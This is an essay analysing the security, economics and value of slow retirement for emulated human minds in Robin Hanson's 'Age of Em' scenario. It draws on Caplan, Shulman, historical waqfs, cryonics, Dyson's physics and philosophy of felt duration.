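A retiree that lives on a fund depends on other people to respect its property rights for as long as it runs. Its landlord has to keep the machine on, its bank has to pay out, and a government has to enforce both obligations. Because the retiree runs slowly, it may not notice in time to respond if one of them fails to do its part.

### Too slow to object

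Grace writes that in an em society, some minds live whole lifetimes while others are getting started on a single thought. If a landlord gives a retiree 30 days' notice to leave its computer, a retiree running at one-thousandth of human speed experiences those 30 days as 43 minutes, just long enough to read the notice and find a lawyer. At a millionth of human speed, it has 2.6 seconds. A landlord running at 1,000 times human speed has 82 years to prepare its case.

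Counting the notice period in the retiree's own time wouldn't work, because thirty days of experience at one-thousandth of human speed take 82 calendar years, which the landlord would experience as 82,000 years. A court could instead let the retiree run faster while responding, but eight hours of experience with a lawyer would cost as much as the retiree normally spends on computing in 333 days. The retiree would then have to pause for most of a year or spend some of its capital.

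The people a retiree deals with are also replaced quickly. If a career lasts a century of experience, a new generation of workers running at speed 1,000 takes over about every five weeks, during which the retiree experiences less than an hour. Within a few hours of the retiree's experience, an official who made it a promise will have retired, and so will several successors.

In *The Ghosts Of Em*, Hanson acknowledges that slow retirees are "closer subjectively to dying soon", because their civilization may become unstable, and that they are slower to respond to events or coordinate with others. A reviewer of Hanson's book thought retirement would be hard to arrange even at a hundredth of the em world's speed, because ten years for the retiree would require that world to stay stable for a thousand of its own years.

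### Hanson's reasons for expecting restraint

In a passage of *The Age of Em* that Caplan quotes on Econlib, Hanson points out that people today don't kill all the retirees and take their belongings, partly because doing so would threaten the legal, financial and political order everyone relies on, and partly because working people have many direct social ties to retirees. He hopes ems will leave ordinary humans alone for the same reasons, if both depend on the same or closely connected institutions. He grants that the cases differ, since people today expect to retire and ems don't expect to become human.

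An em with a long career, however, expects to become a slow retiree. If its generation seizes the retirees' funds, the next generation can do the same to it five weeks later. The argument from shared institutions therefore applies more strongly to retired ems than to the humans Hanson had in mind. A spur that expects deletion at the end of its shift has less reason for restraint, and spurs would do most of the work. A retirement levy that covered every spur would give them a stake in the system as well.

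The argument from social ties is weaker for slow retirees because, by Hanson's own account, workers would rarely see them and would usually be wise to ignore them.

Workers would also gain little by robbing retired spurs if the levy is small. If the economy doubles every month and the levy is 1 percent, seizing all the computing the retirees use would give workers only what the economy adds in about ten hours. With a 100 percent levy, the retirees would use as much computing as the workers do, so seizing it would give workers a month of growth. A month is 83 years to a worker at speed 1,000, so a generous retirement system is much more tempting to rob than a frugal one.

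### Caplan's forty percent

Caplan argued that even a tiny risk becomes a large one when generations pass this quickly. Ems experience millennia in one human year, he wrote, so if each generation had only a 0.5 percent chance of expropriating humanity, the chance per human year would be around 40 percent. He doesn't show the steps, but they are easy to reconstruct. Each generation leaves property alone with probability 0.995, so over n generations

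chance of confiscation = 1 − 0.995ⁿ

With 100 generations in a calendar year, this chance is 39 percent. If a generation is 25 years, that requires ems to run at 2,500 times human speed. At Hanson's typical speed of 1,000 times human speed, there would be 40 generations a year and an 18 percent chance. If a generation is a century-long career, there would be ten a year at that speed, and the chance falls to 5 percent. Over an em era of two years, these three figures become 63, 33 and 10 percent.

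The formula also assumes that each generation's choice is independent of earlier ones. The table drops that assumption in several ways. Every row starts with a 0.5 percent risk in the first generation.

| How the risk behaves afterwards | Chance of confiscation within 100 generations |
|---|---|
| Stays at 0.5 percent, independently each time | 39% |
| Grows by a fiftieth each generation | 79% |
| Shrinks by a fiftieth each generation | 20% |
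| Is 5 percent per generation in one society in ten, and zero in the rest | 10% |
| Is 50 percent per generation in one society in a hundred, and zero in the rest | 1% |

In the last two rows, the danger depends mostly on what kind of society the ems build. If a society has left its retirees alone for ten generations, it is probably a safe one, so the eleventh generation poses less risk to them than the first did.

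Ems have a particular reason to act as earlier generations did. Most would be copies of the best few hundred humans, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's interview with Hanson, and an employer can start each generation from the same saved minds. A generation started this way would begin with the values of the one it replaces.

Caplan expects the opposite trend. In a shorter list of criticisms for Econlib (2016), he wrote that the risk would probably rise, because within a few generations ems would develop a radically separate identity and social network. The second row of the table represents this case. His argument is more plausible for humans, who have never been ems, than for retirees, who remember working beside the ems' predecessors. Nobody knows which row is right, and the 0.5 percent is only an illustration. But even 10 percent a year is a serious risk for an arrangement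 meant to last indefinitely.

Caplan was writing about biological humans, but the number of worker generations in a year depends only on how fast the workers run, so it is the same for any slow owner. A retired em is worse off than a human in two ways. In a calendar year, a human has a full year of experience in which to notice trouble and react, while a retiree running at one-thousandth of human speed has less than nine hours. A human who loses every investment can still grow food, but an em that loses its computer stops running. However, a retiree has much less worth taking, so humans, who Caplan expects to hold most of the wealth, are a far more attractive target.

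Caplan doesn't think any of this will happen, because he expects robot-like ems that would pose no serious threat to anyone. But in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson quotes him as saying that humans would hold all the wealth and that "ems own nothing". A retiree in that world would have no fund to seize, and would run only as long as its owner chose to pay for it.

In *Caplan on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson answered that Caplan had read him as offering more reassurance than he could. Hanson had called it a reasonable hope that humans would become the retirees of the new world, which is "quite different from 'don't worry.'" He could say little about what would come after the em era, even if humans survived its year or two. Caplan replied on Econlib that he wasn't asking for guarantees. He said his own argument implied that humans would probably be wiped out about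 a year into the era, and he asked Hanson to point out any error in it.

Hanson responds by limiting his claim rather than disputing the arithmetic, the 0.5 percent, or the independence assumption, which is the weakest part of the argument. Slow retirees can therefore hope for security, but they have no estimate of how likely it is.

### Workers who face eviction

Shulman's 2008 post on "evicting" emulations, in the collection by Hanson and Yudkowsky, explains why a confiscation might start. Teaching each copy a new skill would be very inefficient, so an investor pays to train one em and then copies the trained one. The untrained copies lose their jobs and soon the computers they run on.

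In Shulman's example, Google is about to evict the Alices, who are experts in one programming language, because a new language is replacing it and Bobs who know the new one will do the work for less. Since waves of retraining keep coming, most working ems can expect to be evicted before long too. Shulman suggests that if the Alices resist, other ems facing eviction may side with them.

He argues that political or violent power often depends more on numbers, skills and access to weapons than on legal ownership. Owners of capital are therefore likely to lose it unless they can reliably make ems obey, by force or by shaping what ems want.

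A slow retiree with a fund owns a little capital, so it would be in danger from desperate Alices. A retiree whose fund has failed is in the same position as the Alices, but is too slow to fight.

Retirees might greatly outnumber workers, but that wouldn't make up for this, because they would be too slow to organize a vote or a defense. If every working machine ran eight-hour spurs one after another, and a 1 percent levy paid for all the spurs to retire, there would be about 130,000 retirees for each working machine. But while a retiree spent two seconds of its own time answering a question, a worker at speed 1,000 would experience 300 days.

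Slow retirement could also reduce the danger itself, because Alices who know that they will retire have less reason to revolt. This is why Hanson thought that lenders might have to guarantee ems a retirement. But the guarantee depends on later generations honoring it, and an Alice who has done Caplan's calculation might prefer to fight while she is still fast.

To prevent revolts, Hanson also suggested that owners keep copies that will become obsolete together on widely separated machines, and train each clan in several skills so that the clan doesn't end when one skill becomes obsolete. Both measures would make mass evictions rarer, which would benefit anyone nearby who owns property. The tracking devices he suggested are more dangerous, because whoever controls one can disable a retiree that has paid its bills.

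### Endowments and frozen bodies

For well over a thousand years, people have been setting up institutions to maintain something forever. One example is the waqf, an Islamic charitable endowment. Its founder permanently gives up a property, such as farmland or a row of shops, and a trustee spends the income on a purpose the founder chose, such as a school or a mosque. Traditionally, nobody could sell or inherit the property, and a judge supervised the trustee. A waqf had more protection than ordinary property because anyone who took it violated religion as well as the law.

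Some waqfs have lasted for centuries. Hürrem Sultan, the wife of Suleiman the Magnificent, founded a soup kitchen in Jerusalem in 1552 that was still feeding people in this century. Smaller endowments did much worse. The economic historian Murat Çizakça traced the cash waqfs of Ottoman Bursa from 1555 to 1823. These funds lent out their capital and spent the interest, and only about a fifth of them lasted more than a century. Bad loans, careless trustees and debased coins could all erode that capital.

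An em running at speed 1,000 experiences a century in five weeks. If retirement funds failed as often per year of em experience as Bursa's funds failed per calendar year, four-fifths of them would be gone in five weeks and only about one in ten million would last a calendar year. That is surely too pessimistic, because funds that survive their early years tend to be sturdier, and an em society could pool small funds into large ones. Still, the Bursa record implies that about a third of the funds failed in each 25-year generation, from all causes. Caplan's 0.5 percent is much lower, but it covers only confiscation.

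Governments have ended many waqfs at once. The sultan Mehmed II seized a large number of endowed estates in the 1470s, and his son Bayezid II gave many of them back after 1481. Muhammad Ali took over much of Egypt's endowed farmland in the early nineteenth century. Egypt and Tunisia abolished family waqfs in the 1950s. These cases weaken Hanson's argument that robbing such owners would threaten the whole legal order, because in each case the state seized the property and carried on. Bayezid's reversal partly supports him, since it shows that confiscation can provoke a damaging backlash. But a retiree could benefit from a reversal years later only if somebody had kept its saved state.

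Cryonics is a closer comparison, because its funds maintain bodies. Cryonics organizations freeze people who have legally died, hoping that future medicine will revive them. They store the bodies in liquid nitrogen, which slowly boils away, so they have to keep buying more.

Of about 17 people cryonically frozen up to 1973, only James Bedford, who died in January 1967, is still frozen. Robert Nelson, whose Cryonics Society of California had frozen Bedford, later kept other bodies in an underground vault at a cemetery in Chatsworth, Los Angeles, and relied on relatives to pay for their upkeep. Some stopped paying, the money ran out, the equipment failed, and nine bodies thawed during the 1970s. Relatives sued, and a jury found against Nelson in 1981. Bedford was never in that vault because his family had taken him back, and for about five years they stored his capsule and paid for the nitrogen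 themselves.

Two later organizations, Alcor (founded in 1972) and the Cryonics Institute (founded in 1976), instead collect the full cost in advance, often through life insurance, and invest it. Between them they now keep several hundred people frozen, and neither has had a disaster like Chatsworth. For ems, this suggests that a clan should set money aside when each copy retires rather than pay its retirees' bills from its workers' current earnings, because those payments would stop as soon as the workers lost interest or lost their jobs. The cryonics record covers only about fifty years, though, and a worker at speed 1,000 would experience that many years in 18 days.

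### Safeguards

Bedford's family noticed a problem and acted on it in time, and a retiree would need a fast guardian to do the same. A guardian em running at 1,000 times human speed could read legal notices, move the fund and argue in court. It would use as much computing as a million retirees at one-thousandth of human speed, so adding one would double the computing used by a pool of a million retirees but add only 0.1 percent for a pool of a billion.

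The retirees could hardly supervise such a guardian. A retiree that checked the accounts every hour of its own time would see them once every 42 days, and the guardian would finish its whole century of work between checks. The pool could limit this problem by replacing guardians often and starting each one from the same saved mind, so that none had time to drift from its original aims. A copy of one of the retirees would be a natural choice, since it would remember wanting to be safe. Each replaced guardian would become surplus and join the pool. The reader who reviewed Hanson's book also wondered whether a charity could afford to collect spurs and run them at a millionth of human speed or slower. Such a charity would resemble a waqf and would need guardians of this kind.

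Pooled insurance works against losses that hit retirees independently. If each of a million retirees has a 1 percent chance of losing its machine to a breakdown or a dishonest landlord, the pool loses about 1 percent of its machines and can replace them out of a small premium. A 1 percent chance that a government seizes everything leads to the same premium, but the seizure would leave the insurer with nothing to pay claims.

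A retiree that owns its machine is safe from bank failures and rent increases. But a machine is easier to seize than a share in a distant company. A slow retiree's machine has few processors for its memory, however, so a fast worker would have little use for it.

Hanson expects good design to keep computers safe from theft. He cites operating-system kernels (the core programs that control a machine) with mathematical proofs of security, and systems in which each program can access only what it has explicit permission to use. These would stop an outsider from breaking in if the proof covers the method of attack, but they wouldn't stop a landlord from cutting the power or a court from ordering the machine's sale.

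Stored copies are the cheapest safeguard, and they suit slow minds especially well. A worker running at 1,000 times human speed loses almost three years of experience if its latest backup is a day old. A retiree running at one-thousandth of human speed loses less than nine hours if its backup is a year old, so it rarely needs a new one. If each storage site had an independent 10 percent chance of failure, the chance of three sites all failing would be one in a thousand. Each extra copy would add about the same storage cost, and somebody could steal it and run it without permission.

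A retiree could combine stored copies with a rule that a missed payment leads to storage instead of deletion. This might matter a great deal, because Bayezid could return confiscated waqf estates, but nobody could restore the frozen bodies that thawed at Chatsworth. A stored retiree can resume after its fund recovers or a friendlier government takes over, if somebody restarts it.

Storing copies in several countries helps only while those countries make their own decisions. In the 2008 debate, Shulman argued that the effective number of independent jurisdictions is declining, and that a leading power would be tempted to use an early advantage in ems to take control of the others. A single world authority could keep every retiree's copies safe, but it could also order all of them deleted at once.

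## How much experienced time slow retirement buys

A retiree whose money and hardware stay safe can run for as long as its civilization lasts. The time it experiences equals its speed relative to a human's, multiplied by the calendar time remaining. If the em era has one year left, a retiree at human speed experiences one more year. At one-thousandth of human speed, it experiences about nine hours. At 1/13,000, the speed that a 1 percent levy on an eight-hour spur would pay for, it experiences about 40 minutes.

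| Speed | One year left | 100 years left | A million years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human speed | 1 year | 100 years | 1 million years |
| 1/1,000 | 9 hours | 37 days | 1,000 years |
| 1/13,000 | 40 minutes | 2.8 days | 77 years |
| A millionth | 32 seconds | 53 minutes | 1 year |
| A ten-billionth | 3 milliseconds | 0.3 seconds | 53 minutes |

A worker at speed 1,000 experiences nine hours in about half a minute. The spur, retired at speed 1/13,000, would need nearly 12 calendar years to experience as much as it did on its one shift.

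Nobody knows how much calendar time is left, but a steady risk of loss gives an average. Let h be the yearly risk, measured like a continuously compounded interest rate, so that the chance of lasting t years is e^(−h × t). The average calendar life is then 1/h years, and

expected experienced time = speed / h

Caplan's illustrative risk of about 40 percent a year corresponds to an h of 0.5, or an average survival of two calendar years. A retiree running at one-thousandth of human speed could then expect to experience about 17 and a half hours. If h were 0.01, it could expect 37 days. Slowing the retiree further makes each calendar year less expensive to run, but it doesn't give the retiree more calendar years.

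### Immortality that looks like dying

Hanson put the slowest speeds worth paying for between a hundred-trillionth and a millionth of human speed. Grace writes that at these speeds "immortality looks a lot like dying". On her middle estimate, someone who had been running this slowly since the beginning of the universe would have experienced about a year. The figure is an hour at the slow end of the range and a thousand years at the fast end.

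The upper figure is too low. The universe is about 13.8 billion years old, and a millionth of that is about 14,000 years. Her other two figures are correct, since a hundred-trillionth is a little over an hour and a ten-billionth is about 1.4 years.

Grace adds that even if the em economy lasted a thousand years, minds this slow would jump straight into whatever came next. That holds at the middle estimate, where a thousand years would feel like about three seconds. A mind running at a millionth of human speed would experience nearly nine hours, enough for a conversation with a friend at the same speed. Over most of the range, though, a mind retired to the slowest speed would experience almost no time before the em economy ended, and it could not know who would be around afterward.

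### Spending the money now, slowly or later

How much experience a sum of money buys can depend heavily on when the retiree spends it. The 1 percent levy on an eight-hour spur pays for 4.8 minutes of computing at today's prices. If the fund doubles every month, the price of computing stays the same, and storage costs nothing, the amount of computing the fund can buy also doubles every month.

| What the spur does with the money | Experienced after one year | Experienced after two years |
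|---|---|---|
| Spends it all at once | 4.8 minutes | 4.8 minutes |
| Runs at a steady slow speed on the whole return | 40 minutes | 80 minutes |
| Runs slowly on half the return and reinvests the rest | 5 hours | 14 days |
| Stays in storage and spends everything at the end | 14 days | 153 years |

The two slow runners also still have their funds at the end. Steady slow running overtakes immediate spending after 1.44 months, the time it takes the return to add up to the original sum. Storage does far better than either because the fund keeps compounding. (To use up 153 years before the end of the second year, even a mind at speed 1,000 would have to start about eight weeks early.)

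The stored spur has to survive until its money is spent. Let K be its fund, as before, and measure the cost of computing (c), the return (r) and the fall in computing prices (d) per year instead of per month. If the spur waits t years and then spends everything,

expected experienced time = (K / c) × e^((r + d − h) × t)

If r + d is greater than h, this grows with every extra year of waiting. If r + d is less than h, it shrinks, and the spur should spend the money at once.

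Steady slow running never buys more total experience than the best alternative schedule. The original fund can be divided into portions, each spent, with its growth, on a particular date. If the fund doubles monthly, a steady life uses half of the original money in the first month, a quarter in the second, an eighth in the third, and so on. Each portion would buy more experience at a later date if r + d is greater than h, or on the first day if it is less. When r + d equals h, all schedules give the same total.

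Under this rule, waiting is worthwhile if the mind is more likely than not to survive until its money buys twice as much computing. With monthly doubling, it needs a better than even chance of surviving a month. Even Caplan's risk of 40 percent a year is far too low to change the answer. In *Variations*, a late chapter of his book, Hanson also expects the cost of computing hardware to fall exponentially during the em era, which makes waiting even more attractive.

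In an economy like today's, the answer could be the opposite. If money takes 15 years to double and computing prices hold steady, waiting buys more expected experience only when the risk of loss is below about 4.5 percent a year. If computing also halves in price every three years, the threshold rises to about 24 percent. Caplan's risk is above both thresholds, so a surplus mind that faced it should spend its money on experience right away.

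If a fund's return doesn't cover the cost of storage, the fund shrinks while the mind waits, so waiting is pointless. Carlsmith estimates that storing a spur costs 13 times what the levy earns. At that rate, the money would be gone in less than four days.

Waiting also works better for one mind than for everyone. Suppose every spur pays the 1 percent levy, goes into storage and leaves its money to grow for two years. Their combined funds would then be enough to buy all the computing the working population uses in a week. If they all tried to spend them on the last day, the price of computing would rise sharply and most would get much less than the table shows.

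### The wine that always improves

If r + d stays above h, waking the stored mind a month later would always be better, so the rule never sets a date for waking it.

Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) reprints a puzzle of this form that the philosopher John Pollock published in 1983. A bottle of EverBetter Wine gets better forever. When should you drink it? Whatever day you choose, you would have done better to wait, but if you always wait, you never drink it.

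A guardian who always followed the rule would likewise never wake a stored mind. Each time the question came up, the guardian would correctly calculate that the mind could expect more experience by waiting, and would leave it in storage. The mind would then have no experience at all, which is worse than if it had been woken on any date.

The average also doesn't show how unlikely survival becomes as the wait gets longer. With monthly doubling and Caplan's risk, a mind that waits ten years has less than a 1 percent chance of waking. Its expected experience is still enormous, because if it survives, its fund will have doubled 120 times. A person might reasonably prefer a shorter life that is much more likely to happen.

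The puzzle is partly resolved by the fact that no real economy can double every month forever. The best time to wake is when r + d has fallen to h. At Caplan's risk, with steady computing prices, this happens when the economy has slowed to doubling about every 1.4 years. Finding that date takes good estimates of growth and danger, and a guardian who is too optimistic about either will wait too long. It is safer for the mind to choose a wake-up date before it goes into storage and to give the guardian no power to postpone it.

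### What remains for slow running

A mind that cared only about its expected total experienced time would therefore either spend its money at once or go into storage. A mind would choose slow retirement only for some other reason, and it could have several.

One reason to choose slow running over storage is doubt about being restarted. A slow retiree is already running, and it can complain, however late, if its guardian neglects it. The amount of doubt needed to make slow running the better choice depends on how fast the economy grows. If the economy doubles monthly, a spur that stored itself for a year would get about 490 times as much experience as a steady slow runner, so storage has the higher expected total unless the chance of a restart is below about one in 490. A mind might well think its chances were worse than that if nobody had any reason to remember it. In a slow economy, a year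 of waiting adds only about 5 percent, so a mind with even a 10 percent doubt about being restarted would do better to spend the money at once.

A mind may also value its first extra hour more than its thousandth. A spur that has just decided something important might care a great deal about having an afternoon to write it down, and much less about whether its later life lasted 10 days or 14. Economists have a standard result for a similar saving problem. A person who values each doubling of spending equally does best by spending a constant share of the fund each year, equal to the yearly risk of death. A retiree would spend its fund on running faster. With monthly doubling and Caplan's risk, it would spend only about 6 percent of its return at first and reinvest the rest, so it would start very slowly but its speed would double about every month.

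A retiree in a fast-growing economy has good reason to start slowly and speed up as its savings grow. If it lives on half its investment return and reinvests the rest, it starts at half the speed of a retiree that spends the whole return, catches up after two months, and has had more total experience after less than four. In the retirement Hanson describes, by contrast, an em whose investments go badly slows down repeatedly.

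Some minds will also want to follow their old team's work or keep talking to a friend of the same speed, and they would lose that by skipping to the end, even if they got more hours there. An em could combine the two arrangements by waking from storage at intervals, as Reason suggests. At each waking it could check its fund, ask about its guardian and choose the next date. It would get most of the benefit of compounding if it spent little each time, and it would find out about trouble after one interval instead of never.

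### Lasting into the next era

At most retirement speeds, a retiree would experience hours at best before the em era ends, so their prospects depend mostly on what comes afterwards. Hanson told Klein that humans and retired ems "will care greatly" about what follows the em era. Reason's reviewer expects artificial superintelligence that isn't based on emulating human brains.

Suppose a retiree running at one-thousandth of human speed has a 1 percent chance of lasting through the change, and that the society afterward would run it at the same speed for a million calendar years. It can then expect ten years of experience after the change, compared with at most a day before it. Almost all of the expected value of its retirement comes from one unlikely outcome, and the estimate depends on the chance of survival and the length of the run afterward, neither of which anyone can measure.

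The next era could also be very short. The industrial era had lasted two or three centuries when Hanson wrote, and he expects the em era to last a year or two. If the era after that were shorter by the same factor, it would last a few days, and the retiree would experience a few minutes of it. Hanson doesn't make this prediction, but the calculation shows that reaching a new era is worth little in itself. The retiree needs a long period of calendar time in which somebody is willing to run it.

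Storage would preserve a mind through the change as well as slow running would, and more cheaply. But a stored mind can run again only if someone still has suitable hardware and software and wants to use them. A running retiree only has to be left on, and its running is evidence that the equipment works. However, running it is a continuing expense, which a new government looking for savings may notice sooner than a stored disk. It isn't obvious which option would be safer.

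### Unlimited experience on finite energy

In *Time Without End*, the physicist Dyson (1979) asked whether slowing down could let life continue forever. He considered the far future of an expanding universe in which every society has a limited store of energy.

Dyson assumed that consciousness depends on a creature's structure, not its material. He proposed that if a creature were copied with all its energies reduced by some factor, and its surroundings were cooled by the same factor, the copy would have the same experiences, slowed by that factor. A creature's speed would then be proportional to its temperature, and its power use to the square of its temperature. At half the temperature, it would think half as fast but use a quarter of the power, so each thought would take half as much energy.

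Suppose a creature lives for a year at some temperature, then two years at half that temperature, four years at a quarter, and so on. Each stage contains the same amount of experience but uses half the energy of the stage before. The total energy never exceeds twice what the first year used, while the total experience grows without limit.

Dyson found that this fails because of waste heat. As a creature cools, the power it can radiate falls with the cube of its temperature, faster than the heat it produces, so below a certain temperature it can't get rid of all its heat. His remedy was hibernation, in which the creature stops thinking for long periods while its radiator keeps working. It spends a smaller share of its time awake as it cools. In his worked example, doubling the creature's total experience takes 16 times as much calendar time. He calculated that a society as complex as present-day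 humanity could live this way forever on about as much energy as the sun radiates in eight hours.

Slowing down an em on a computer doesn't make its thoughts cheaper, as it would for the minds Dyson described, and below the break-even speed it makes them more expensive. The em can get unlimited experience from a limited sum only if the money is in a fund that earns a return.

Krauss and Starkman, in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, argued that Dyson's plan also fails for physical reasons. Astronomers had found evidence that the expansion of the universe is accelerating. If the cause is a cosmological constant, a fixed energy in empty space, then the universe will never cool below a certain temperature. A creature could get colder than that only by using energy for refrigeration, so a finite supply of energy would support only a finite amount of experience. *The Beginning and the End* (2013)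 cites Dyson's own later writing for the point that his scheme doesn't work if the acceleration continues.

Krauss and Starkman also thought hibernation would fail in any expanding universe. They argued that the sleeper needs an alarm clock, which uses energy and will eventually break. If nobody is awake to repair it, the sleeper never wakes. An archived em whose guardian disappears is in the same position. Krauss and Starkman's most general argument is that a finite system has a finite number of states. If it gives off heat as it computes, it must drop to a lower-energy state each time, and it eventually runs out of states.

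In *Is Life Analog or Digital?*, Dyson replied that both sides were right about different kinds of life. He conceded that digital life, which stores information in separate states, can't last forever, but argued that analog life, which uses continuously varying quantities, might. His example of analog life was a cloud of dust grains from a Fred Hoyle novel, which could keep spreading out as it cooled and so gain new states. His example of digital life was a person whose mind had been copied into a computer. Hanson also expects emulation hardware to be digital, so Dyson's defense of eternal life doesn't cover ems.

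Freese and Kinney (2002), in *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe*, were more hopeful about the physics. If something other than a cosmological constant drives the acceleration, the universe's minimum temperature may keep falling, in many cases fast enough for Dyson's plan to work. They also suggested that a system in such a universe would keep gaining lower-energy states, which would answer the argument that it must run out of them, though they called this speculative.

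None of these limits is likely to end a retiree's life. Krauss and Starkman allow that life with a metabolism like ours could in principle continue for more than 10⁵⁰ years, but at Caplan's risk, a retiree would be unlikely to last ten years.

Even in the hopeful case, Freese and Kinney conclude that individuals are mortal, because a finite system in an accelerating universe can store only a finite number of memories. An em would reach this limit much sooner, since its brain is only the size of a human's. If it ran long enough, it would have to lose old memories to make room for new ones. Dyson thought immortality hardly worthwhile if one must eventually erase every trace of one's origins.

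## Whether a slow life is worth having

A retiree running at one-thousandth of human speed needs about six weeks of calendar time to live through one subjective hour. Adding up the hours from different retirements only makes sense if an hour is worth about the same at every speed, and philosophers disagree about whether it is.

### Clock time or experienced time

In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2011) propose that, for minds that run at unusual speeds, subjective length is what counts whenever the length of an experience matters in its own right. They do not argue for this principle. One puzzle behind it is whether a court that sentences an uploaded mind to years in prison should count calendar years or the years the prisoner experiences. By their principle, a headache that lasts a calendar month counts as only 43 minutes long for a retiree running at one-thousandth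 of human speed.

*Experiencing time, and pain* (2020), a post on the blog Vacchablogga, argues that two experiences are equally good or bad if they are exactly alike to the person having them. A ten-minute pain during which time seems to pass at double speed feels just like a five-minute pain at the normal rate, so the two are equally bad. The author calls people who accept this subjectivists, and people who judge by clock time objectivists. He admits to a lingering feeling that the ten-minute pain is worse, but attributes it to the thought that a longer pain is simply more pain, which he thinks assumes the point in dispute.

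In *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2025), Mogensen challenges the subjectivists to explain what felt duration is. It can't be a belief about how much time has passed, since someone who suffers for six minutes and thinks it was five is no better off for the mistake. He examines two theories he finds attractive and argues that neither gives felt duration any importance of its own.

One theory holds that how long an experience feels depends on how fast our thoughts run compared with events around us. A student whose steering failed at 60 miles an hour reported that the car seemed to take five minutes to stop, though it took a few seconds. On this theory, the skid felt long because his thoughts were racing. Mogensen accepts that this may explain the feeling, but he sees no reason why a pain should be worse just because the sufferer's thoughts run faster than events around them.

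According to the other theory, experience is a series of frames, like a film, and an event feels longer when it fills more frames. Mogensen sees one general reason why extra frames would make a pain worse. Consciousness might flicker on and off, and more frames might leave less unconscious time between them. But then the pain is worse because it fills more clock time, which is the objectivist's view.

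If clock time is the right measure, slow retirement provides a lot of welfare for very little computing. A retiree run at one-thousandth of human speed would get a full year of contentment, or of misery if miserable, from the computing that a human-speed emulation uses in about nine hours. Mogensen draws a similar conclusion about animals in *Why I'm skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, where he recommends giving less weight to quick-sighted birds and more to slow animals such as the leatherback turtle. He sees a 10 to 30 percent chance that animals differ in their rate of experience in a way that matters morally. Jason Schukraft, whose research prompted the paper, had put the chance at 70 percent.

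Many people resist this because of a thought experiment about simulations, which Mogensen describes. Tiny probes record everything that happens in Simone's nervous system from birth to death. People later use the recording to simulate her life, sometimes in under an hour and sometimes over decades. Each simulated Simone has the same experiences in the same order and can't tell how fast she is running. It seems obvious that all the runs are equally good for her.

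Mogensen replies by imagining a much simpler mind, with almost no memory, that feels one constant pain for one second. A second mind feels the same pain for two seconds. Every instant of the shorter pain can be paired with an instant of the longer one that feels the same. By that test the two pains are indistinguishable, yet the longer one is surely worse.

Mogensen also answers the argument that Simone's runs must be equal because the computer performs the same computation each time. This argument relies on the Turing machine, an abstract model of computing that has no clock. He points out that critics have long considered this a defect of the model, because real thinking takes time. His reply removes one reason to think the runs are equal, but doesn't give an independent reason to think they are unequal.

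The two-second pain is less of a problem for emulated minds than for minds in general. An em on digital hardware passes through a definite series of steps. At a given speed, two seconds of pain take twice as many steps as one second, while slowing an em down adds no steps. A subjectivist can therefore agree that the two-second pain is worse and still hold that Simone's slow run is worth the same as her fast one. Mogensen objects that counting discrete experiences leads to absurd conclusions for a mind whose experience is continuous, which is a real difficulty for a general theory but hardly affects comparisons of the same em at different speeds.

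Clock time is an awkward measure for a mind that spends most of its time waiting. A reader of Mogensen's summary observed that lowering a chip's clock speed only lengthens the pauses between signals, which travel as fast as before, and thought these pauses mattered no more than time spent unconscious. A slow retiree that takes turns on a shared processor spends nearly all its time paused. If it is unconscious while it waits, an hour of its experience takes up no more conscious clock time than a fast mind's hour on the same processor, so both sides agree that the two hours are worth the same.

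Suppose instead that the mind stays conscious while it waits, and its last experience continues until the next one replaces it. Mogensen allows that human consciousness might work this way, like a screen that holds each image until it refreshes. But a mind waiting in memory is in much the same condition as an archived one. If waiting minds kept their last experience, someone archived with a toothache would feel it for as long as the archive lasted, which is very hard to believe.

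That leaves retirees that run continuously on a few processors of their own. Their thoughts would be spread over more working time, so an objectivist should value their hours more. But then the value of a retirement would depend on whether the operator gave each retiree a small machine or had a thousand of them share a large one, even though no retiree could tell the difference. It seems more reasonable to count the hours as the retiree experiences them, while leaving some room for doubt.

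### Ghosts, status and old friends

Pleasure and pain are only part of a good life, and slowness affects some of the other parts much more. In *The Ghosts Of Em*, Hanson compares slow retirees to ghosts and points out that emulated minds have to pay for speed, so how alive they are depends on how much money they can spend.

Slowness would give retirees the weak influence and slow speech of ghosts, but other parts of the comparison have little to do with speed. The ghosts of folklore are also cold and sad, avoid company, and can't let go of old quarrels. A retiree has no particular reason to be cold or sad, and Hanson expects older ems to be calmer and more trusting than younger ones and to prefer peace to excitement.

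Hanson also expects faster ems to have higher status and each speed class to form a social class. A retiree at one-thousandth of human speed would rank more than six classes below a typical worker. Hanson thinks giving each em one vote would work badly, and that weighting votes by speed is feasible. Under that system, a worker at 1,000 times human speed would have a vote weighing a million times as much as the retiree's.

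He argues that poverty would hurt ems less than it hurts poor people in rich countries, because most ems would be poor. This applies to retirees only if they compare themselves with each other. That would come naturally if most spurs retired, since slow minds would then be the great majority.

Losing touch with working friends is a more definite loss, since retiring to one-thousandth of human speed effectively ends every friendship with a working em at once. The retiree can hardly talk to a friend working at 1,000 times human speed, and letters are no better. During the hour the retiree spends writing one, 114 years pass for the friend, so the reply would probably come from a stranger.

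*The Age of Em* also mentions attractions of being slow, including remembering a long history and dealing with humans. A retiree that slows from speed 1,000 to human speed can make friends with ordinary people and see the same sunsets. One at a thousandth of human speed can't hold a conversation with humans, but at the end of a two-year em era it would remember the beginning as about 17 hours ago, while the workers around it would know that time only from records.

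Slowness also makes it easier to help someone in trouble. If a retiree at 1/13,000 of human speed panics, a guardian has nine calendar days to find the cause before the retiree has been frightened for one minute.

### Caplan's doubts about a comfortable retirement

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson wrote that poor ems needn't suffer hunger, exhaustion, pain or sudden death, and could count on excellent entertainment and "a comfortable indefinite retirement" when they were no longer competitive. Caplan quotes this on Econlib and thinks it greatly overstates the quality of their lives. He asks why the ems' creators wouldn't threaten them with these miseries to make them work harder, and adds that the best way to make such threats credible is to carry them out without mercy.

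In an exchange that Caplan reproduced on Econlib, Hanson answered that he had never claimed no ems would be slaves, only that there was no good reason to expect most of them to be. Most people in history were not slaves, even where competition was fierce. Research on motivation suggests that threats of pain help only with the most routine physical work. He thought the best comparison for ems was the few hundred most productive people alive today, who are not motivated by threats of pain.

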